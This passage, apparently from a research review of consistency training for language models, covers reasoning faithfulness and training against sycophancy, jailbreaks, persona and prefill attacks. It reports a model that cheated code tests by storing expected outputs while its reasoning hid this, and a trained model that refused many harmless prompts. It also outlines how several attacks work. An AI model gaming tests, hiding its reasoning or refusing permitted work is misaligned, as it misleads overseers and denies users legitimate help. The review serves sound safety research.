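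Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a path supports its answer, and used that probability as an additional reward. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share of mismatches on a set of visual puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.6%. Smaller models had mixed results. On MathVision, a set of visual competition maths problems, Qwen2-VL-2B's mismatches rose from 47.0% to 54.8% and its accuracy fell from 15.4% to 11.7%. The researchers suggest that small models often write reasoning with too little content for the reward to improve.

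Reasoning can also match the answer and still be wrong. For the 7B model on MathVision, the share of responses that were consistent and right rose from 9.1% to 15.5%, while the share that were consistent but wrong rose from 30.2% to 53.8%. Part of this increase probably comes from responses that previously had no answer to judge, because mismatches among responses that could be judged fell only from 15.8% to 8.3%.

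The weight of the new reward also mattered. CORA scales the rewards for accuracy and consistency separately before combining them. When Cao and colleagues simply added the two, mismatches fell further on three of five benchmarks, to as little as 0.5%, but accuracy was lower on all five. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports a similar conflict: the accuracy reward stopped improving once training also rewarded faithfulness.

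CORA's reward favours the answer that a path supports, even if that answer is wrong, so it conflicts with the consistency penalty on a faulty path. The two are compatible only when all the paths imply the same answer.

### Where does the answer get its information?

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, offer a more general definition. In faithful reasoning, information from the question reaches the answer through the written path. They break this down into three properties:

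- The path is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer.
- It is complete if, once the path is known, the question adds almost nothing. In symbols, I(A; X | R) is close to zero, where X is the question.
- It is necessary if changing the path would change the answer.

The penalty lowers I(A; R | x), the information that the path adds about the answer once the question is known. Completeness concerns roughly the reverse, which is whether the question adds information about the answer once the path is known. I(A; R | x) is zero for a model that ignores its reasoning, and it can also be zero for a model whose paths all lead soundly to the same answer. The first model's reasoning is incomplete whenever the answer depends on something in the question that the path leaves out, while the second model's reasoning can be complete. Measuring completeness alongside the penalty could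 therefore help to distinguish sound agreement from ignored reasoning.

Jia and colleagues estimated completeness by blocking the model's access to the question while it produced its answer, then using KL divergence to measure how far the answer distribution moved. To estimate necessity, they blocked access to the reasoning path instead. Both measures were unreliable. In a model trained to repair code, the completeness measure varied erratically with the model's certainty when its answers were nearly certain, so a large value could reflect that certainty rather than a shortcut.

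The KL measure of necessity ranked two models in the wrong order. Jia and colleagues added hints to GPQA questions. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in its reasoning 89.4% of the time, compared with 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, but the KL measure rated Qwen's reasoning as less necessary. Gradient-based measures, which estimate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the question or the path, ranked the models in the expected order. They are also approximations, since a small change may not have the same effect as replacing a whole step.

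Jia and colleagues also changed how reinforcement learning updates the model, without changing the reward. In their most consistent method, only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update. They tested it on a code-repair task where models learned to pass the visible tests by storing the expected outputs. The reasoning almost never revealed this trick after ordinary training but usually did with the new method, although the model still cheated. On maths problems, the model was just as likely to follow a wrong hint under the new method, but the hint appeared in its reasoning far more often.

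### Can a model ignore harmless changes and respond to harmful ones?

The two aims conflict only if training treats all differences between paths the same way. An answer should stay the same when a path uses different wording or another valid method, but it should change when a mistake alters what the path implies. A combined objective would apply the consistency penalty to differences in wording or valid method, and a sensitivity term to mistakes that alter what the path implies. For Henry's trip, the penalty would compare 60 − 20 − 15 with 45 − 20 and leave out the faulty path.

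Akter and colleagues have some evidence that the aims are compatible. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, their training also raised the share of answers that stayed the same after a harmless rewording, from 78.2% to 94.3%. But they reworded the input, not the reasoning path, and their loss had no consistency penalty.

Telling the two kinds of change apart is harder. In arithmetic, a program can work out what an edited path implies, so training could reward that particular answer instead of any change. This would close the loophole in Akter and colleagues' objective, but it would also teach the model to answer 40 after the faulty path instead of silently repairing the mistake. The model would need to learn to write out its corrections, so that the full path implied 25. Programs can rarely work out what a path implies outside mathematics and formal logic. When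 Akter and colleagues tried questions that required searching for documents, sensitivity reached only 34.9%.

Developers could also combine the penalty with Jia and colleagues' masking, though nobody appears to have tried this. They would block the answer's access to the question while computing the penalty, and use only paths they have checked. In the earlier example with log-odds of 3 and 1, the model could then no longer lower the penalty by drawing on the question, and reading the harder path better would be the more useful change.

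### What a direct test would need to measure

The accuracy results for MCC-KD can't show whether students stopped using their reasoning. A direct test would be to train students with and without the penalty, then change the reasoning each one writes and see whether its answer changes.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes whether a model needs its reasoning from whether wrong reasoning constrains what follows. Researchers test the first by cutting the reasoning path short and the second by inserting an error. The penalty could affect the two differently. A model trained with it might still need a path to reach the right answer but disregard any single mistake in that path.

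The choice of measure could decide whether the penalty appears to teach a model to ignore its reasoning. Jia and colleagues found KL measures unreliable when answers are more certain, and the penalty tends to make them so. It would be safer to count how often the answer changes to the one that the edited path implies. Scores based on prediction are biased toward repeatable answers. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) scores reasoning by how predictable it makes the model's answers to altered questions. In one case, the consistency of those answers fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and the faithfulness score fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mainly because answers that vary between samples can't be predicted reliably. A consistency penalty could therefore raise such a score just by making answers more repeatable, even if the student had stopped using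 its reasoning.

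## Does consistency hold when the prompt changes?

MCC-KD varies the reasoning path but keeps the wording of the question fixed. People phrase the same question in many ways, add irrelevant details or mention the answer they expect. A new wording can lead the model to write different reasoning paths, which the consistency penalty doesn't directly control, so a model that answers the training questions consistently may still change its answer when a question is reworded. Chen and colleagues tested transfer to new problems, but not to new wordings of the same problem.

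Yao, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *Your Language Model May Think Too Rigidly*, provide some evidence that varying the reasoning in training data helps less than varying the questions. They trained small Llama models on labelled, artificial logic and arithmetic problems, without a consistency penalty. When the training questions always listed the facts in the order needed to solve them, Llama-3.2-3B did well on new questions in that order but much worse when the facts were shuffled or reversed. Adding solutions to the same questions with the steps in different orders helped only slightly. Shuffling the facts in the questions and adding irrelevant ones made the model accurate on all the orders. They left paraphrases for later work.

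### Training a model to answer as if the prompt were clean

Changing a prompt can change an answer that should stay the same. A sycophantic model agrees with a user's wrong opinion, and a jailbreak disguises a harmful request so that the model complies. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to treat such a "wrapped" prompt like the "clean" one, which contains the same question or request without the misleading text.

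Their simpler method, which we can call output matching, has the model respond to the clean prompt before training starts. It then trains the model to write the same response, y, after the wrapped prompt. The loss is −log q(y | wrapped), where q is the model in training. If p₀ is the original model's distribution of responses to the clean prompt, the average loss is

entropy of p₀ + KL(p₀ ‖ q)

Training can change only q, so the loss is lowest when the response to the wrapped prompt matches the original response to the clean prompt. The original response is a fixed target, whereas symmetric KL lets both distributions change.

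The difference matters when the misleading prompt makes a model more confident. Suppose the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 after the clean prompt, but gives the wrong answer 0.9 after the user suggests it. As in the earlier calculation for two reasoning paths, symmetric KL would move the wrong answer's probability to about 0.74 after both prompts. Output matching would move the right answer's probability after the misleading prompt to 0.6. Because its target is fixed, output matching also removes the incentive to give every question the same answer, much as stored votes did for Shafayat and colleagues.

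Output matching also trains the model to repeat any mistakes in its clean answers. If the model wrongly complies with a direct harmful request, it learns to comply with the disguised version too. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only training examples where the model refused the direct request but complied with the disguised one. This filter depends on a judgment about which behaviour is right, so it serves a similar purpose to labels.

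Their other method, activation matching, compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. It penalizes the squared distance between the activations for the wrapped prompt and the original model's activations for the clean prompt. The penalty covers every layer but only the text at the end that both prompts share, because including all positions made training unstable. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, Irpan and colleagues replaced the wrapped prompt's activations with the clean ones, and the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, up from 49%.

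### Results and costs

Irpan and colleagues trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash against sycophancy and, separately, against jailbreaks. The table gives percentages before and after output matching. The first column of results shows how often the model avoided a wrong answer that the user suggested. The last column shows how often it answered harmless prompts written to look harmful.

| Model | Avoids wrong suggestion | Complies with jailbreak | Answers harmless prompt |
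|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 → 61.7 | 54.4 → 2.1 | 95.2 → 92.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 → 80.0 | 71.3 → 3.5 | 93.3 → 90.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 → 74.0 | 88.8 → 33.7 | 98.1 → 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 → 79.5 | 76.4 → 11.0 | 97.1 → 89.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 → 89.2 | 67.8 → 2.9 | 98.1 → 73.1 |

The jailbreak tests included both familiar and new kinds of disguise, so the models learned more than a list of known attacks. But Gemini refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts, partly because of how Irpan and colleagues chose the final model. Other settings gave smaller gains with fewer mistaken refusals. The researchers also left out the examples of harmless requests that developers normally include in safety training.

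Activation matching reduced sycophancy about as well as output matching. It was weaker against jailbreaks, cutting Gemini's compliance only to 52.2%. Gemini still answered 95.2% of the harmless prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, output matching moved the activations for the two prompts further apart, so a model can give the same response to two prompts without processing them in the same way.

Training on the model's own responses also protected its other abilities. On MMLU questions without a suggested answer, Gemini's accuracy fell only from 90.3% to 89.1% after output matching for sycophancy. It fell to 66.4% when the target responses came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, the teacher in MCC-KD. This is a reason to avoid training a newer model on an older model's reasoning paths.

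These experiments don't test consistency across reasoning paths, and Gemini's reasoning mode was turned off. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) keeps the one-way design, in which the teacher receives the direct request and the student receives the disguised one. Its jailbreak test uses new requests in the same format as the training data, so it measures transfer to new requests more than to new kinds of disguise.

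### How far does the protection extend?

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) added two internal targets. Attention matching uses JS divergence to compare how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. MLP matching compares activations inside the layers that process each token separately. The team trained five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to resist wrong suggestions, then also tested them on a benchmark that measures how often a model agrees with the user's opinions, where 50% would mean no sycophancy.

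| Training | Effect of wrong suggestions, relative to before | Agreement with user's opinions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 90% |
| Output matching | 95% | 78% |
| Activation matching | 3% | 80% |
| MLP matching | 10% | 84% |
| Attention matching | 8.5% | 84% |

The internal methods almost eliminated the effect of wrong suggestions on multiple-choice questions, but this resistance carried over only partly to users' opinions, which the models still usually agreed with.

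Output matching did much worse in Gautam and colleagues' experiments than in Irpan and colleagues'. It also failed to reduce jailbreaks in Gemma-3-27B, where the success rate went from 49% to 51%. Gautam and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, while Irpan and colleagues updated the existing attention weights and tuned the learning rate for each method. The training data and tests also differed, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Attention matching cut the success rate for Gemma-3-27B to 24%, but raised it from 6% to 27% for Qwen3-4B, which had refused almost everything before training.

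Gautam and colleagues then applied the methods to four other problems. Output matching worked on all of them, while the internal methods had mixed results.

In persona attacks, a list of harmless-looking facts about a notorious person leads the model to adopt that person's identity and views. A Gemma model given 32 facts adopted harmful personas in 93% of tests. After training with output matching on a single persona, it adopted none of the 44 personas tested, 43 of which were new to it. It also stopped adopting harmless personas, which could be a drawback for users who want role-play. MLP matching also blocked the personas, but it lowered the model's alignment score for harmless personas from 90 to 60 out of 100.

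In prefill attacks, the attacker supplies the beginning of the model's response. Output matching, combined with a little ordinary training on refusals, reduced the extra compliance this caused from 52% to 0% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% in Gemma-3-27B. Activation and attention matching can't work here because a language model processes each token using only earlier ones. The attacker's text comes after the prompt, so the prompt's activations are the same with or without it, which leaves no difference to penalise. MLP matching has the same limitation unless combined with output matching.

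The third problem was that Gemma-3-27B's responses came to sound distressed when a user rejected its answers 20 times. Output matching reduced the share of highly distressed responses on the last turn from 62% to 0% for open-ended requests and from 89% to 0% for puzzles. The internal methods made such responses more common in five of six comparisons. Gautam and colleagues point out that most of a long conversation has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so these methods had no suitable target.

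The last problem is that fine-tuning a model on harmful advice in one narrow area can make it behave badly more generally. If developers include a system prompt describing the bad behaviour during this training, the model may behave badly only when that prompt is present. After training on dangerous sports advice, three models still gave misaligned answers 29% to 40% of the time when Gautam and colleagues restored the prompt. Output matching with fewer than 200 examples per model cut this to nearly zero. On the same dataset, paraphrased and indirect versions of the prompt produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. This is the study's clearest evidence that stability can extend to new wordings.

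Transfer between different problems was less predictable. In Gemma-3-27B, output matching on jailbreaks cut one measure of sycophancy by 58%, though it didn't reduce jailbreaks. MLP matching on sycophancy made the model more resistant to prefill attacks, but raised its average distress score on puzzles from 4.5 to 5.9 out of 10. In a blog post, Gautam, Shah and colleagues say they cherry-picked the strongest methods for these tests, so the results may overstate typical transfer.

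Even moving the same text within the prompt can reverse the effect of training. After output matching on the distress problem, Gemma-3-27B's average alignment score in persona attacks rose from 53 to 63 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 78 to 48 when they came after it. It isn't clear whether this training also made the model refuse more harmful requests, because the paper reports a change from 0.49 to 0.87 as the rate of successful attacks in one place and as the rate of refusals in another.

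### Why matching tokens need not match answers

*Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR* adds a one-way KL penalty to reinforcement learning with labels, for models that answer questions about images. During training, an adversary slightly changes the numbers that represent the instructions to try to lower the reward. The penalty then pulls the model's next-token probabilities with the changed instructions towards those it gives with the original ones.

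The method made Qwen2.5-VL-7B more robust to new prompt templates. With ordinary reinforcement learning, changing the template lowered accuracy by 4.4 points on MathVista and 6.7 on a set of pathology questions. With the new method, accuracy rose by 0.3 points on MathVista and fell by 0.8 on the pathology questions. But the method also trained on five templates and used a more detailed reward. A version with these two components but no adversary scored within random variation of the full method on the exam questions, so the penalty may have contributed little. The new training also didn't prevent a large drop when the researchers turned MathVista's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. Every model, with or without the training, lost about 47 to 49 points.

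Matching token probabilities doesn't guarantee matching answers, because a single token can decide the answer. Suppose a solution to the problem about Henry's trip has 1,000 tokens, and two prompts give the same probabilities at every token except the one that determines whether the solution subtracts the last 15 miles. The model subtracts them, and so gets the right answer, 90% of the time after the original prompt but only 10% of the time after the reworded one. The KL divergence at that token is 1.76, but the average over the whole solution is only 0.0018.

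The total divergence over all tokens limits how much the answers can differ, if it is measured on text the model writes itself and the same rule extracts the answer in both cases. An average divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 1 over 1,000 tokens, and by Pinsker's inequality the probability of an answer could still differ by up to 0.71.

In practice, the method also compares the two prompts on the same existing text. When the model writes its own solution, one different step can lead to text on which training never compared the two prompts. The penalty can also be large even when the answers match, because two correct solutions may use different words. For these reasons, the researchers leave open whether lowering their penalty brings the final answers closer together. MCC-KD avoids the averaging problem by comparing only the answer tokens.

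### Becoming more stable without a penalty

Models can also become more stable across wordings without a loss term that compares the wordings. In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 100 competition maths problems, each with three paraphrases. They drew 16 solutions per paraphrase and counted a paraphrase as solved if at least one solution was right. The table shows how often each model solved all three paraphrases of a problem. "Distilled" means they trained the base model on another model's solutions, and "released" means the developer's own finished model.

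| Model family | Base | Distilled | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 65% | 87% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 5% | 21% | 20% |

Of the problems that the base version of Qwen3-4B solved in at least one wording, it failed 51% in another wording. For the released version, the figure was 6%. On the original wording, the average share of samples giving the most common answer rose from 20% in the base version to 70% in the released one. Any study of a consistency penalty therefore needs to compare it with ordinary training.

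The measure depends heavily on accuracy. If each sample is right 5% of the time, independently of the others, a model will find a right answer to all three paraphrases 18% of the time. If each is right 20% of the time, the figure rises to 92%. The Qwen3 results therefore show that the models became much more likely to find a right answer under every wording, but not that they gave the same answer every time.

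The released DeepSeekMath model had gone through reinforcement learning, yet did no better than the distilled version. This suggests that its reinforcement learning added little robustness, but doesn't prove it, because that training started from DeepSeek's own fine-tuned model rather than the distilled one in the table. Li and colleagues didn't test that fine-tuned model.

### A warning from image classifiers

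Research on images shows how easily a consistency penalty can make a model appear robust. An adversarial example is an image with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) penalises the difference between the logits for a clean image and its adversarial version. The paper reported the best defence until then against a standard attack.

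Early signs suggested that the pairing itself wasn't the main cause. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts that pairing random clean images also seemed to help, even though the images could belong to different classes. Making the logits for a cat and a lorry more alike can't teach a classifier which changes to ignore. Penalising large logits helped too. *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) argues that logit pairing worked mainly by shrinking the logits, much like label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

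Symmetric KL can behave in nearly the opposite way. In the earlier example, with logits of 2.20 and 0.41, the squared difference is 3.2, and halving both logits cuts it to 0.8. Adding 2 to both, which lowered the symmetric KL, leaves the squared difference unchanged. Penalties that seem to encourage the same agreement can therefore push a model's confidence in different directions.

Most of the apparent protection disappeared under stronger attacks. Standard attacks find harmful changes by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. If training makes that gradient uninformative, the attack can fail even though small harmful changes still exist. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) found that the two versions that need less computation largely worked this way. Pairing clean and adversarial images provided some robustness, but much less than the original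 results suggested.

The same concern applies to jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues tested some ways of disguising harmful requests that were absent from training, which is a better test than repeating familiar ones. But an attacker who can experiment with the trained model may find weaknesses that a fixed set of prompts misses.

### When the answer should change

A model can also become too consistent. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed that they could change what an image depicted while leaving a classifier's output almost the same. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that training classifiers to ignore small changes can make this problem worse. They made small edits to handwritten digits that changed which digit people saw, but classifiers trained this way kept their original answers.

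This happens because such training treats every change below a certain size as irrelevant. A consistency penalty on prompts similarly treats the difference between the prompts in each training pair as irrelevant. If one of those differences matters, or if the model learns too broad a rule, the model may ignore information it needs.

Gemini's refusals of harmless prompts are one example, because the model became less able to distinguish harmful requests from those that only looked harmful. The sycophancy results could hide a similar problem. Irpan and colleagues trained and tested their models on wrong suggestions, so a model that had learned to reject whatever answer the user proposed would also score well. Tests with correct suggestions would reveal this. The researchers acknowledge that their models might learn to ignore too much and that their evaluations weren't exhaustive.

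In their maths tests, Li and colleagues changed the numbers in each problem, which changed the answer but not the method of solution. The Qwen3 models got better at solving both these versions and paraphrases, so they had learned more than to repeat one answer to a familiar problem.

A test of the consistency penalty could pair each rewording with a small edit that changes the correct answer. For example, if Henry makes the second stop 10 miles before the end instead of 15, the distance between the stops rises from 25 to 30 miles. A model that still answers 25 would be wrong, but it would look consistent in a test that only measured whether its answer changed.
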